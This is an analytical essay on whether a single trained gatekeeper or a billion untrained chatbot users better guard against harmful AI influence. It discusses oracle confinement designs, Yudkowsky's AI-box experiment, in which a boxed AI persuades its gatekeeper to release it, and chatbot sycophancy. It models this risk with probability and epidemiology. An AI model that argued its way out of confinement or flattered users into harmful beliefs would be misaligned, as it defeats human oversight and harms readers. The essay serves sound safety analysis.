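# One trained gatekeeper or millions of untrained readers as the safeguard against harmful AI influence

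## The guarded oracle and the public chatbot

An oracle AI is an AI that affects the world only by answering questions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom first suggested the name, according to *Oracle AI*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, a discussion site where much early writing on AI safety appeared. People have proposed the idea many times because it seems to let them use a very capable machine without the danger of letting it act. In the usual picture, one person, the gatekeeper, talks to the confined AI, and only that person can release it or act on its advice.

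Chatbots also began as systems that answer questions, but nobody confined them to a laboratory. OpenAI put ChatGPT on the web in November 2022, other companies followed, and more than a billion people now use such systems. Most of these readers have no training in resisting harmful influence, and none is formally assigned to guard against it. In both settings, text on a screen can lead a person to believe or do something harmful that they otherwise would not have. A conversation with that result counts as a successful influence.

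### Why the early writers worried about the human

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined the idea at length in *Thinking inside the box*, published in the journal *Minds and Machines*. They worried that a superintelligent system would have great power to steer the future according to goals that might be flawed, and correcting this in general had proved harder than expected. Confinement seemed a more modest approach. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous.

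Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom consider the human the weak point in guarding an oracle. Engineers can cut the machine's network connection and seal its hardware, but someone still has to read its answers for it to be useful. The researchers therefore advise operators to forbid long undirected conversations, ask narrow questions, limit the output and use independent experts.

A long, open-ended conversation gives a persuader time to learn what moves the listener, and to try again when something fails. A narrow question has an answer that someone can check, and it leaves little room for anything else. Shorter output leaves fewer sentences in which to build a case. An expert who took no part in the conversation reads the answer without the trust or sympathy it may have built up. These restrictions also make the oracle less useful and less pleasant to deal with, which would matter a lot once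 companies had chatbots to sell.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, took the limit on output much further. They pointed out that even a perfectly confined AI can affect the world through its answers. As a worst case, they assumed that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, that it gets its highest reward for escaping, and that at least one possible answer would get it out. They then looked for designs that would stay safe even under those assumptions.

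One of these is the counterfactual oracle. With some small probability, an "erasure" hides the oracle's answer from every human, and an automated system later compares the answer with what happened and assigns a reward. Otherwise, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero before people read its answer. The reward is R = I_E × S(F, o), where I_E is 1 in an erasure and 0 otherwise, and S scores the answer o against the true value F. Because the oracle can earn a reward only when there is no reader to manipulate, its best policy is to answer accurately.

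The other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, picks from a fixed list of answers that people already have good reason to think safe. In the extreme case it can answer only yes or no. Armstrong and O'Rourke warned against getting around the limit by splitting an answer between two oracles. Suppose the designers trust any message of up to 5 bits, but the question has 1,024 possible answers, so an answer takes 10 bits. If they ask two oracles for 5 bits each, the combined answer can be dangerous even though each half is harmless, unless someone can check and reward the first half before asking for the second. For a similar reason, they required that a single oracle be rewarded one answer at a time. A series of answers can be dangerous even when each of them is safe, which is a more precise version of the old worry about long conversations.

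Both designs are meant to prevent escape. The model largely excludes cases where a wrong or flattering answer hurts the reader while the AI stays contained. Armstrong and O'Rourke also admitted that they did not know how easily answers could manipulate people or what precautions people would take when using oracles, and people turned out to take few.

### The AI-box test

In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, published the most exact description of a gatekeeper, in the rules of a game he called the AI-box experiment. One person plays a confined AI and another plays the gatekeeper, and they talk over a private text channel. His page opens with an imagined argument. Someone proposes sealing an AI in hardware with a single channel to its original programmers, and another person replies, "Humans are not secure." The proposer insists that nothing anyone typed could change their mind,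 so the two agree to play. The AI player would owe the gatekeeper $10 in the first game and $20 in the second if he failed to talk his way out.

The rules give the gatekeeper most of the advantages of preparation. By default, the gatekeeper's character knows the AI project intimately and understands at least as much of the theory about advanced AI as the person playing the role. The player knows beforehand that the AI will argue for its freedom, and can resolve to refuse as firmly as they like. They may resist with logic, illogic or a flat no, and may even drop out of character. The AI wins only if the gatekeeper voluntarily lets it go, so tricking them into typing the words of release does not count.

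Other rules work against the gatekeeper. The conversation runs for a minimum time, two hours in the early games, and the gatekeeper has to stay engaged throughout. The gatekeeper may not talk to real friends about it. If they ask for a week to think things over, the AI player can announce that the week has passed. The gatekeeper also decides alone, with both the physical ability and the social right to open the box.

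Yudkowsky set that last condition on purpose. He remarked that a real AI could escape by persuading a night janitor with a cellphone if security were lax enough, but the test leaves that case out unless the players agree on it in advance. The omission suits his purpose, which was to answer people who could not imagine changing their own minds. It also removes the person a real AI would presumably try first, a janitor who has a phone but no briefing and no authority over the project.

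He sketched several variants for others to try, since he said he lacked the time himself:

- The AI must convince all the members of a committee, or a majority of them.
- One player simulates a whole committee.
- The gatekeeper has the physical ability to free the AI but not the social right.
- Every committee member is able to free the AI, but they have the right to do it only in unison. The AI can talk to any member in secret, and that member may report the talk to the others, truthfully or falsely.
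- The AI can also win by getting the gatekeepers to accept a "Trojan Horse" gift, and a third party judges whether that has happened.

A committee can be safer or less safe than a single gatekeeper, depending on how many members must agree to release the AI. If all of them must agree, the AI has to persuade even the most stubborn member. If any member can release it alone, it has to persuade only the most pliable one, and each added member gives it another chance.

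The Trojan Horse variant comes closest to what people worry about with chatbots. Under the standard rules, a gatekeeper who accepts a complex blueprint for a nanomanufacturing device has not lost, even if a real AI could use the device to escape. A chatbot's readers never formally decide whether to release it. They accept advice, code, plans and reassurance, and any harm comes from how they use what they accept.

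The games are weak evidence. Yudkowsky himself called the results strictly anecdotal, and his rules keep everything but the outcome secret, so outsiders cannot see why the AI side has won surprisingly often. The cryptographer Hal Finney suggested holding a public conversation with the gatekeeper beforehand, where third parties could offer reasons to keep the box shut. That would have made a defeat more convincing to onlookers and prepared the gatekeeper about as well as a person can be prepared.

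### The same exchange with a billion readers

ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, and more than 100 million people pay for it, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026), which draws on an OpenAI press briefing of 2 December. It had 100 million weekly users in November 2023 and 400 million in February 2025, according to OpenAI figures listed by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026).

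"A billion users" has meant several things in 2026. In June OpenAI gave a monthly figure for ChatGPT. In July, CTV News reported, it said that its "models" had reached more than a billion active users, and it did not confirm a billion weekly users for ChatGPT itself until August. Google's Gemini app has also reached one billion users, according to the Associated Press's *Google misses revenue expectations, Alphabet stock sinks in early after-hours trading* (2026), but that count is monthly, as is Meta's figure of more than a billion for its own assistant. *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia*, from the Polish broadcaster TVN24, warns against comparing either with ChatGPT's weekly figure. The figures can't be added together either, since many people must use more than one service. The weekly 1.2 billion is best read as a rough minimum.

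| | Gatekeeper in the AI-box test | Reader of a public chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Number | One | More than 1.2 billion a week on ChatGPT alone |
| Training | Knows the project and the theory behind the worry | None needed |
| Warning | Knows that the AI will try to persuade them | At most a general notice that replies may contain mistakes |
| Length | A fixed minimum, with no leaving early | From one question to months of daily talk |
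| Topic | Whether to release the AI | Whatever the reader brings up |
| Access | Sole power and right to release the AI | Whatever the reader's job, skills, money or authority allow |
| Who else sees it | Nobody, by rule | Usually nobody at the time, though the provider may keep a record |

The table understates how different the two warnings are. A gatekeeper knows what the other side wants and can treat every sentence as an attempt to get it. A notice that a chatbot can make mistakes prepares users for a wrong date or an invented reference, but not for persuasion. In an ordinary chat, there may also be no plan to detect. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy, can strengthen a harmful belief without any goal behind it, so watching for an opponent offers little protection. OpenAI has worked on reducing sycophancy in the model itself. According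 to Asianet Newsable's *ChatGPT Tops 1B Weekly Users As OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.6*, an updated model for paying subscribers offers corrections where simple agreement would mislead.

Commercial practice on the length and topic of conversations has been almost the opposite of what Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom advised in 2012. They wanted to forbid long undirected conversations. In August 2026, OpenAI lifted the message limits on standard text chats for free accounts, as Asianet Newsable reported. The questions are also broad. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI*, an announcement about its advertising business, presents ChatGPT as a place where decisions take shape. The same announcement credits advertising with helping to keep the free tier available. That arrangement gives a provider little financial reason to keep conversations short.

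In some respects, though, the ordinary reader is better off than the gatekeeper. They don't have to stay in the conversation for two hours. They can close the window, look the claim up, ask a friend, or take an actual week to think it over. Some of the gatekeeper's vulnerability in the game may come from rules that remove these defences. But the defences only help readers who use them, and a lonely or badly frightened person may not.

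The settings differ most in access, meaning what a persuaded reader is able to do. The gatekeeper can take one action with enormous consequences. A typical reader can spend their own money, stop taking a medicine, quarrel with their family or write a bad report at work. But some of the chatbot's 1.2 billion readers will run laboratories, administer networks or command soldiers, and the provider did not pick them for their resistance to persuasion. For any act that one person can carry out alone, the public is like Yudkowsky's committee in which every member holds a key. It is closer to his committee that must be unanimous when an act needs several people to agree, because one persuaded reader can then do little alone.

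AI systems are also gaining more access to the world. OpenAI's "dots", personal agents introduced in September 2026, run continuously and act without a prompt. Mediasat reports that, with permission, they can sign in to a user's accounts on websites and, for some American subscribers, pay for purchases, though the user confirms every payment. Such a system is no longer an oracle by the definition above. The user who confirms its payments is a minor gatekeeper, making many small decisions without being briefed on any of them.

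### Three views of the reader

One view is that a billion readers are a weaker safeguard than one gatekeeper. People differ in how likely a single conversation is to influence them, and with enough conversations, some will involve very susceptible people. The average reader's good sense is then no protection, because the safeguard fails even if only the most susceptible reader is influenced.

Others conclude from the same numbers that millions of readers are the better safeguard. No reader has the gatekeeper's power to release the AI, so manipulating one of them usually does limited damage, and with so many people using a model, its faults show early. This is part of the case for iterative deployment, in which developers release successive models to the public to find and fix faults while the stakes are still limited.

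Another view is that safety in both settings has always depended less on the reader than on how developers train the model, what providers block or monitor, and the people and institutions that can intervene before a persuaded reader does serious harm. Agents that act without a prompt give this view some support, because their users have fewer chances to refuse.

People disagree partly because they have different harms in mind. If one persuaded person could cause a disaster, the most susceptible reader matters most, but only if that reader also has the necessary access. Delusions and financial losses add up person by person, so they depend much more on how often influence ordinarily succeeds, and finding a fault early can spare many people. Assessing either kind of harm requires figures for how often conversations end in successful influence and how unevenly the risk is spread across readers.

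## From a rate per conversation to expected harm

The total number of successful attempts at influence depends on the number of conversations as well as the success rate per conversation. If N conversations take place in a year and each has the same chance p of ending in successful influence, the expected number of successes is N × p. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, the expected number is 0.01 for a thousand conversations and 10,000 for a billion.

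For some harms, what matters is the chance of at least one success. Each conversation passes harmlessly with probability 1 − p. If the outcome of one conversation has no bearing on any other, all N pass harmlessly with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^N. When p is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is almost exactly −p, and the formula comes very close to 1 − e^(−Np). The chance then depends only on the product Np:

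| Expected successes (Np) | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 | 63% |
| 3 | 95% |
| 10 | 99.995% |

While the expected number of successes, Np, is well below 1, doubling the number of conversations roughly doubles the risk of at least one success. Above about 3, at least one success is nearly certain, and further conversations only add to the number of successes. At a rate of 1 success per 100,000 conversations, it takes about 69,000 conversations to reach a 50% chance of at least one. A gatekeeper who has 1,000 conversations a year would need 69 years to have that many, and a chatbot with 100 million a day would need about a minute.

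The figure of 100 million conversations a day is an assumption, and probably a low one. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used it in *Who's in Charge?* to convert rates they measured in conversations with Anthropic's Claude into daily counts. They called it conservative because ChatGPT alone had more than 800 million weekly users. Spread over today's 1.2 billion weekly users, it comes to about 30 conversations per user per year.

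N also keeps growing. According to OpenAI figures listed by IT之家, ChatGPT went from about 900 million weekly users in February 2026 to 1.2 billion in the autumn. If each user had as many conversations as before, the success rate per conversation would have had to fall by a quarter to keep the number of successes level.

### Additive and threshold harm

Many of the harms people worry about are additive, which means that they grow with the number of people influenced. One reader loses savings to a bad scheme and another stops taking a medicine, and the total is roughly the number of successes times the average damage. If h is the average harm from one success:

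Expected additive harm = N × p × h

Threshold harm is a large harm that requires influencing only one person with the right access. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a similar case that involved no machine persuasion. In 1859, when Australia had almost no wild rabbits, the grazier Thomas Austin had a dozen or two European rabbits shipped there. Many other people could have done the same. Austin thought a few rabbits could do little harm, but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. A second importer a year later would have made little difference.

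The formula for threshold harm needs three more quantities. Let q be the share of conversations in which the reader has the necessary access, p_a the susceptibility of those particular readers, and L the size of the harm. Then:

Expected threshold harm = L × (1 − e^(−N × q × p_a))

For a gatekeeper, q is 1, because every conversation is with the one person who can release the AI. For the public, q is tiny but N is enormous, so the comparison depends on their product, qN.

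### An illustrative comparison

The numbers in this example are illustrative, not measured. A gatekeeper has 1,000 conversations a year with a confined AI, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of ending in release. The expected number of releases is 0.01, so the chance of a release during the year is about 1%. A chatbot has 100 million conversations a day, and each has the same 1 in 100,000 chance of ending in successful influence. About 1,000 conversations a day therefore end in successful influence, or 365,000 a year.

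If the chatbot's harms are all additive, its expected harm is 365,000 × h, compared with 0.01 × L for the gatekeeper. The two are equal when a release is 36.5 million times as bad as an average successful influence. If an average success does $1,000 of damage, a release would have to do $36.5 billion of damage for the two to be equal. Early writers on oracles had much worse outcomes in mind. If L is as large as they feared, the gatekeeper has the larger expected harm, even though a release happens only about once a century.

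The comparison changes if some of the chatbot's readers could do as much damage as the gatekeeper. The two risks are then equal when the chatbot has 1,000 conversations a year with such people, or 1 in every 36.5 million of its conversations. This is true for any rate p, as long as p is the same for the gatekeeper and these readers. If each of them has 30 conversations a year, about 33 people would account for the 1,000.

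Beyond that point the risk climbs quickly. If 1 conversation in a million is with someone who has gatekeeper-level access, the yearly chance of a disaster is 31%, and at 1 in 100,000 it is 97%. Below it, the public can be very safe. Nobody outside the laboratory can release a properly confined AI, so q is zero for that act, and the risk stays at zero however many conversations take place.

It is tempting to suppose that the break-even point must move if untrained readers are more persuadable than a forewarned gatekeeper. If they are ten times as susceptible, the chatbot has 3.65 million successes a year and ten times the additive harm. But the break-even point for threshold harm depends only on the readers with access. If they are as careless as everyone else, 100 conversations a year with them are enough to match the gatekeeper. If their training or experience makes them harder to move than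 the gatekeeper, it takes more:

| Susceptibility of readers with access, compared with the gatekeeper's | Conversations a year with them that match the gatekeeper's risk | Share of all conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times as high | 100 | 1 in 365 million |
| The same | 1,000 | 1 in 36.5 million |
| One tenth | 10,000 | 1 in 3.65 million |
| One hundredth | 100,000 | 1 in 365,000 |

The example probably overstates the threshold risk from an ordinary chatbot, because it uses one rate for very different outcomes. The AI in the box was assumed to seek release and argue for it. An ordinary chatbot could flatter someone into abandoning a treatment without making a laboratory worker more likely to release a pathogen. The threshold formula should use the rate at which conversations lead people with the necessary access to commit the catastrophic act. That rate could be a thousand times lower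 than the rate for all harmful influence, which would make the break-even share a thousand times higher. It could also rise sharply if a future model had a goal that such an act would serve.

### Steady losses and rare disasters

If the rate stays fixed and conversations are independent, the chatbot's yearly total varies little. The standard deviation of such a count is about its square root, here roughly 600, so the total would fall within about 1,200 of 365,000 in nineteen years out of twenty. An insurer could price losses that steady, and a provider that cut the rate by 5% could see the drop in the yearly total if the cases were being counted.

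At a 1% yearly risk, the gatekeeper's harm is zero in about 99 years out of 100 and L in the remaining one, so it is never close to its average in any single year. The chance of ten years in a row without harm is 90%, so a clean ten-year record is weak evidence that the gatekeeper is reliable.

People who agree on both expected values may still disagree about which arrangement is worse. Someone who judges only by expected harm will choose the arrangement with less of it. Someone else will give extra weight to the gatekeeper's failure because nobody may be able to undo it, whereas a society that suffers 365,000 separate injuries can still notice them, compensate people and change the AI product. The injured readers could fairly object that this extra weight puts a hypothetical disaster ahead of their certain injuries.

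### Why the average misleads

All of these calculations use one average rate for many different people. An average of 1 in 100,000 could mean that every reader runs the same tiny risk, about 0.03% over 30 conversations. It could also mean that 999 readers in every 1,000 are immune and the remaining one has a 1% chance of being influenced each time. That reader has a 26% chance of being influenced at least once over 30 conversations, a year of ordinary use, and a 95% chance over 300. If everyone talks to the chatbot equally often, the expected total is much the same in both cases, but in the second a warning to everybody would be largely wasted because most readers are immune.

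Susceptible readers may well talk to the AI more than others do, which makes the average even harder to interpret. Heavy users appear many times in a sample of conversations, so the rate per conversation can be much higher than it would be if everyone talked equally often.

People with access may also be more or less susceptible than others. Employers screen and train people who handle dangerous materials, which should lower p_a. But Bostrom and colleagues describe a selection effect that works the other way. Some people never acquired the means to carry out a risky project because they decided long ago that it was a bad idea, so those who do have the means are more likely than average to favour going ahead. The people equipped to run a dangerous experiment would therefore be the readers most sympathetic to a model's arguments for it. Experts also use chatbots for their own technical work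 and may have grown used to getting good answers.

One person's conversations are not independent of each other either. *Technological folie à deux* (2025) describes a feedback loop in which a chatbot's tendencies and a vulnerable user's biases reinforce each other, so that false beliefs harden while the user becomes more isolated. Sharma and colleagues similarly argue that people who act on distorted beliefs end up in situations that reflect the distortion, and that the effects compound. If each affected reader has 20 successful conversations a year on average, 365,000 successes a year involve only 18,250 people. Each of them is probably much worse off than someone who was misled once, so the average harm h rises as the number of victims falls.

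The same objection applies more strongly to the gatekeeper, because all 1,000 conversations are with the same person. A yearly risk of 1% might mean that any gatekeeper could give way on a bad day, or it might mean that one gatekeeper in a hundred would give way within the first year and the others never would. After ten years, the chance of a release is nearly 10% in the first case and still 1% in the second. The chance could also be higher than in either case, because an AI that remembers earlier conversations can learn what persuades that person.

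Finally, everyone who uses a given version of a chatbot talks to the same model, so a fault in it reaches all of them at once. Suppose that 99 versions out of 100 never influence anyone harmfully, and the other does in 1 conversation in 1,000. The average rate is still 1 in 100,000. But if each version lasts a year, most years have no cases of harmful influence and one year in a hundred has 36.5 million, so an insurer could no longer rely on a steady yearly total.

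A shared fault favours the public in one respect, because it lowers the yearly chance of a disaster. With 1 conversation in a million involving gatekeeper-level access, that chance was 31% when failures were independent. It is only about 1% if all the risk comes from one bad version in a hundred, because the failures then fall in the same year instead of spreading over many. In that year, though, several people with access would probably fail together, making possible a harm that needs two or three accomplices.

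### Committees and weakest links

The voting rule can change the risk by a factor of tens of thousands in the committees Yudkowsky suggested. Suppose the AI has a 10% chance of persuading each of five members, independently of the others. If all five must agree to release it, the chance of release is 0.1^5, or 1 in 100,000. If three are enough, the chance is just under 0.9%. If any one member can release it, the chance is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%.

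These results become more extreme when some members are easier to persuade than others. If one member has a 46% chance of being persuaded and the other four have a 1% chance each, the average is still 10%. But the committee in which any member can act alone fails 48% of the time, while the one that must be unanimous fails about once in 217 million attempts.

A unanimity rule relies heavily on members judging independently. Suppose that one time in 50 the AI finds an argument that convinces everybody, and the rest of the time it persuades each member a little less often, so that each member's overall chance of being persuaded is still 10%. The unanimous committee then fails about 2% of the time, which is 2,000 times as often as before. For the committee in which any one member can act, the chance of failure drops slightly, to 36%. Five colleagues who have read the same books, or who ask the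 same chatbot to check the proposal, may therefore provide much less protection than five independent judges.

This problem can arise without anyone manipulating the group. Bostrom and colleagues imagine several well-meaning people, each of whom can launch a project alone and judges its value with some random error. If the project is harmful by as much as the typical error, each person has about a 16% chance of thinking it worthwhile. With four people, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about half. They call this the unilateralist's curse. In Condorcet's jury theorem, a group's average judgment improves as the group grows. Here the reverse happens, because the most optimistic person decides whether the project goes ahead.

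The remedies Bostrom and colleagues propose include a majority vote, which follows the middle opinion and so ignores a single outlier, and having each person become more cautious as the number of others who could act increases. In one version of their model, each of two people should go ahead only if they estimate the project's value at more than 0.54, measured in the same units as the typical error. With four people, the threshold rises to 1. By the same reasoning, an engineer whom a chatbot has just convinced to switch off a safety system should consider how many colleagues with the same access might have heard the argument and refused. But most of these remedies, they note, require people to recognise the situation they are in. Someone alone with a chatbot has little reason to think of the others who could act.

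Economists have studied the same structure as a question about effort. Hirshleifer's (1985) correction to his 1983 article *From weakest-link to best-shot* gives the extreme case as X = min x_i, where x_i is what person i contributes and X is the protection that the whole community receives. For example, if each person builds one stretch of a flood wall, the lowest stretch determines how well the wall protects everyone.

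The economist Hal Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applied Hirshleifer's scheme to computer security. He compares three rules, under which a system's reliability depends on the sum of everyone's efforts, on the smallest effort or on the largest. Each person weighs the benefit of a working system against the burden of taking care. He concludes that when efforts add up, a larger group is more reliable, because it is more likely to include someone who finds it easy to take care. Under the weakest-link rule, the person who finds it hardest sets the level for everyone. He finds that a larger group is then less reliable, because it is more likely to include someone who finds it very hard.

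Protection against threshold harm depends on the least vigilant reader with access. A laboratory can choose a gatekeeper who finds vigilance easy and pay them to stay vigilant. The provider of a public chatbot takes whoever signs up, and some of the people with dangerous access will be exhausted, grieving or uninterested in checking what they read.

Varian's result depends on people being different. If everyone in his model is identical, adding members to a weakest-link group doesn't change its reliability. In the formula 1 − (1 − p)^N, by contrast, every extra conversation adds risk even if all readers are equally careful. Engineers call this Lusser's law. APMdigest's *Availability Probabilities* explains that if a system needs every part to work and the parts fail independently, its reliability is the product of theirs, so it is less reliable than its weakest part. If each reader has one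 conversation and resists 99.999% of the time, the probability that all of them resist is 99% for 1,000 readers, 37% for 100,000, and about 1 in 22,000 for a million.

The right model depends on whether a person's susceptibility is fixed or varies from day to day. If an argument either works on a given person or doesn't, the outcome depends on the most susceptible reader, and adding equally resistant people does not increase the risk. If anyone can give way on a bad day, the risk grows with the number of readers, even if they are all equally resistant. Real readers are presumably a mix of the two.

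People on a flood wall can see that a single gap would drown everyone, including themselves, so each of them has a strong reason to do their share. But a chatbot user with unusual access may not know that anything depends on their scepticism in a particular conversation.

### Small risks spread over many people

For additive harm, the most susceptible readers may matter less than they seem to. In epidemiology, a large number of people at low risk can produce more cases of a disease than a small number at high risk. In one set of figures for Down's syndrome, mothers under 30 had a risk of 0.7 per 1,000 births but accounted for 51% of cases, because they had 78% of all births. Mothers of 40 and over had a far higher individual risk but accounted for only 13% of cases, because they had 1% of the births.

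Chatbot harm could follow the same pattern. Suppose that vulnerable readers take part in 1% of conversations and are 20 times as susceptible as everyone else. They then account for about 17% of successes, and a provider that protected all of them would not prevent the other 83%. If they are 99 times as susceptible, they account for half, and at 1,000 times they account for 91%. Whether to concentrate on vulnerable people or on the whole public therefore depends on how much more susceptible vulnerable people are, which has to be measured.

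Some evidence suggests that the risk is concentrated in certain kinds of conversation. In *Safety Nudges* (2026), a study of automatic warnings to chatbot users, physical-health conversations made up under 6% of the sample, but the system flagged 68.8% of the turns in them. That figure may exaggerate how much these conversations differ from others, since most of the flags were for relying on a chatbot about health or legal matters, which is more likely to come up in conversations about health. A flag also marks a possible problem in the text, not actual harm to a reader. In simulated mental-health conversations, *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) found that risk depended strongly on the combination of a user's vulnerability and what they wanted from the conversation. Even so, it treats a modest minimum risk in every conversation as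 serious, because millions of people now bring such concerns to general-purpose chatbots.

When low-risk people account for most of the cases, the best measures tend to work on everyone at once. A measure that does a lot of good for a population offers very little to each person in it, which epidemiologists call the prevention paradox. If a provider halves the rate in the illustrative example, it prevents 182,500 successful influences a year, but the average reader's yearly risk falls only from 0.03% to 0.015%. Readers will never notice that reduction, though they may well find the chatbot less agreeable.

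A small harm to each person can also outweigh a small benefit. In a World Health Organization trial, the cholesterol-lowering drug clofibrate seems to have killed more people than it saved, although fatal complications affected only about 1 patient in 1,000 each year. A safeguard that makes a chatbot slightly worse at answering a billion people's medical questions needs similar scrutiny. Removing a harmful feature, such as excessive flattery, is usually safer than adding a new intervention, much as giving up smoking is safer than taking a new drug for life.

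Because all of a chatbot's users are exposed to the same model, the model's contribution to harm is easy to miss. If everyone smoked 20 cigarettes a day, a study comparing people with and without lung cancer would find only differences in individual susceptibility, and lung cancer would look like a genetic disease. Similarly, a study comparing harmed and unharmed users of one chatbot will find that they differ in loneliness, illness or how heavily they use it. Those findings may be correct and can help identify who needs protection. But to learn how much the chatbot contributes, researchers have to compare different models, or the same model before and after a change.

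Varian's analysis of legal liability suggests a rough way to divide responsibility. When safety depends on the sum of everyone's efforts, he finds that the party who can reduce failures at the lowest cost should bear the cost of those failures, though he cautions that this holds only in rather special circumstances. For the additive harms of chatbots, that party will often be the provider, which can change the model for every reader at once. When safety depends on the weakest link, making one party liable is not enough in general, and everyone has to meet a standard of due care. Professions that control dangerous materials already do something similar by asking each member to follow the procedures whatever the others do.

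### What would have happened anyway

Successful influence covers only harm that would not have happened otherwise, so the rate p is the difference between the rate of harm with the conversation and the rate without it. People who count bad outcomes after conversations will usually overestimate p. Suppose that after 1 conversation in 100,000, the reader decides to stop taking a medicine they need. If four in five of those readers would have stopped anyway, after reading a forum or talking to a relative, the chatbot is responsible for 73,000 cases a year instead of 365,000. For a slow-moving condition, the chatbot may only have brought the decision forward by a few weeks.

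Net harm can even be negative. According to *Technological folie à deux*, some users describe psychological benefits from chatbots, including fewer suicidal thoughts, alongside the growing evidence of harm. If a model talks two people out of a harmful act for every one it talks into it, closing the service would increase total harm. Those benefits don't help the person it harmed, and regulators do not normally let a manufacturer offset injuries against rescues. But a comparison of safeguards has to count both harms and benefits, because the alternative to a chatbot is rarely a careful human adviser with time to spare.

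This adjustment shrinks the public's additive harms much more than the gatekeeper's threshold harm. Readers could already acquire false beliefs or lose money in many other ways before chatbots existed. A confined AI can get out only through the gatekeeper, so if the gatekeeper gives in, nearly all of the resulting harm is due to the conversation. The main exception is when another laboratory would soon have released a similar system, in which case the gatekeeper's refusal mostly delays the harm.

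## Can warning and training protect a reader?

In the illustrative comparison, a trained gatekeeper and an untrained reader each had a 1 in 100,000 chance of giving way. Most people would expect the gatekeeper to do better because they know what is coming and have prepared for it. If training made people a thousand times less likely to give way, the gatekeeper would be a far stronger safeguard than the public. The evidence so far suggests a much smaller effect, though little of it comes from people in the gatekeeper's position.

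### Outcomes of the AI-box games

Yudkowsky played two games in 2002, and the gatekeeper let him out in both. According to Yudkowsky's page, the gatekeepers were Nathan Russell in March and David McFadzean in July. In a mailing-list reply to Hal Finney that July, Yudkowsky wrote that the second game had lasted about four hours, twice the agreed minimum.

People later offered him thousands of dollars if he could do it to them. He played three more games, winning the first and losing the next two. He stopped because he disliked the person he became when he started to lose.

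Five games, three of which ended in release, are too few to give a rate. Even if the gatekeepers had been a random sample of people, the true figure could lie anywhere between about 15% and 95%. The sample was far from random, because Yudkowsky's stated policy was to play only against people who wanted to box a real AI and who said they could not imagine how it would persuade them. He made an exception for the games played for more money, whose gatekeepers seemed to him more curious than convinced. Both of the confident gatekeepers, who played in 2002, gave in, but only one of the three curious ones did. That might mean that confidence is a weakness, or that a large sum of money makes people try harder. The difference might also be chance, which would put both 2002 games among the three releases 30% of the time.

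Other people have since played the AI box game, with mixed results. In *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, Datawitch describes being certain of beating a housemate of roughly equal ability, then, after about four hours, typing the words that released the AI. Another LessWrong member, playing as the AI, lost a first game and won another against a different opponent seven months later. That player thought AI victories were rare among the many games people had played.

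Several readers of Datawitch's account replied that they had won as gatekeeper, one with ease. Another reader wondered how many such wins go unreported. These missing reports could greatly distort the published record. Suppose the AI side wins 5 games in every 100, and players write up all 5 but only 5 of the 95 that the gatekeeper won. Half of the published games would then end with the AI's release.

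The secrecy rule makes it hard to learn more from the games that people report. Yudkowsky explained in 2002 that anyone who read a transcript would say they'd never have fallen for that and go on believing themselves immune. But without the transcript, readers can't check whether a gatekeeper might have given in for a reason that no real guard would have, such as wanting the public to take AI risk seriously. One commenter suggested that a trusted third party could read the log and report whether that had happened. Datawitch defended full secrecy, saying the conversation would have gone differently without it.

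Having a human play the AI could bias the results in either direction. A person has far less skill and knowledge than the AI they represent, so the games may understate the danger. But the games may also overstate it, because the rules let the AI player dictate the result of any test the gatekeeper runs, and the gatekeeper knows that nothing terrible will follow from saying yes. A real guard could check the AI's claims and would have much more to lose.

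If the players' accounts are honest, the games show that someone who has firmly decided to refuse can still give in. Beyond that, Yudkowsky's label of "strictly anecdotal evidence" seems right. The games can't show how much a warning helps, because every gatekeeper had one. Measuring that would take a second group of gatekeepers who did not know that the AI would argue for its release.

Prisons provide a much longer record of people asking to be let out. In Byzantine Laser's forum thread *The AI Box Experiment*, a participant passed on a colleague's counterexample that many prisoners presumably argue for their release, but very few get out that way. The participant argued that this is because a prisoner has to persuade a whole system. A guard who wanted to help would still have to get the prisoner past colleagues, and would risk punishment. If that is right, prisons are secure mainly because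 no single guard has enough access to free a prisoner, and less because guards are hard to persuade.

### Fifteen minutes as a language model

A randomised trial can compare trained people with untrained ones, which the games could not do. Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, tested LLMimic, a tutorial of about 15 minutes in which people play the part of a language model in training. They first predict the next word of a text, as a model does when it learns from large amounts of writing. Then they answer questions by imitating examples, and finally pick the better of two acceptable answers, much as developers use human preferences to shape a model's replies. A wrong choice worsens an on-screen score. The tutorial also explains why a model can be biased or confidently wrong, and how it can tailor an appeal to a particular person.

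The researchers recruited American adults online in December 2025 and kept 274 for the analysis. Of these, 141 had been randomly assigned to take the tutorial and 133 to watch an 11-minute video on the history of AI. Each person then talked to one of three persuasive chatbots, all built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. One asked for a donation to the charity Save the Children, another tried to get money for no particular cause, and the third helped people book a hotel in New York while promoting certain hotels as "featured". In the first two scenarios, participants could pay up to $100 in money they knew was imaginary.

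| Scenario | Went along after the video | Went along after LLMimic |
|---|---|---|
| Charity donation | 41 of 54 (76%) | 36 of 52 (69%) |
| Money for no cause | 11 of 34 (32%) | 11 of 42 (26%) |
| Promoted hotel | 27 of 45 (60%) | 21 of 47 (45%) |
| All three | 79 of 133 (59%) | 68 of 141 (48%) |

Fan and colleagues report that training lowered the odds of going along by 42%. Odds are the number of people who went along divided by the number who didn't, and when an outcome is this common, they change by a larger percentage than the share of people who went along. That share was 19% lower with training (48.2%, compared with 59.4% without it). Part of this difference is due to chance, because more of the trained group happened to face the request for money, which most people in both groups refused. If each of the three scenarios is given the same weight in both groups, the reduction is about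 16%.

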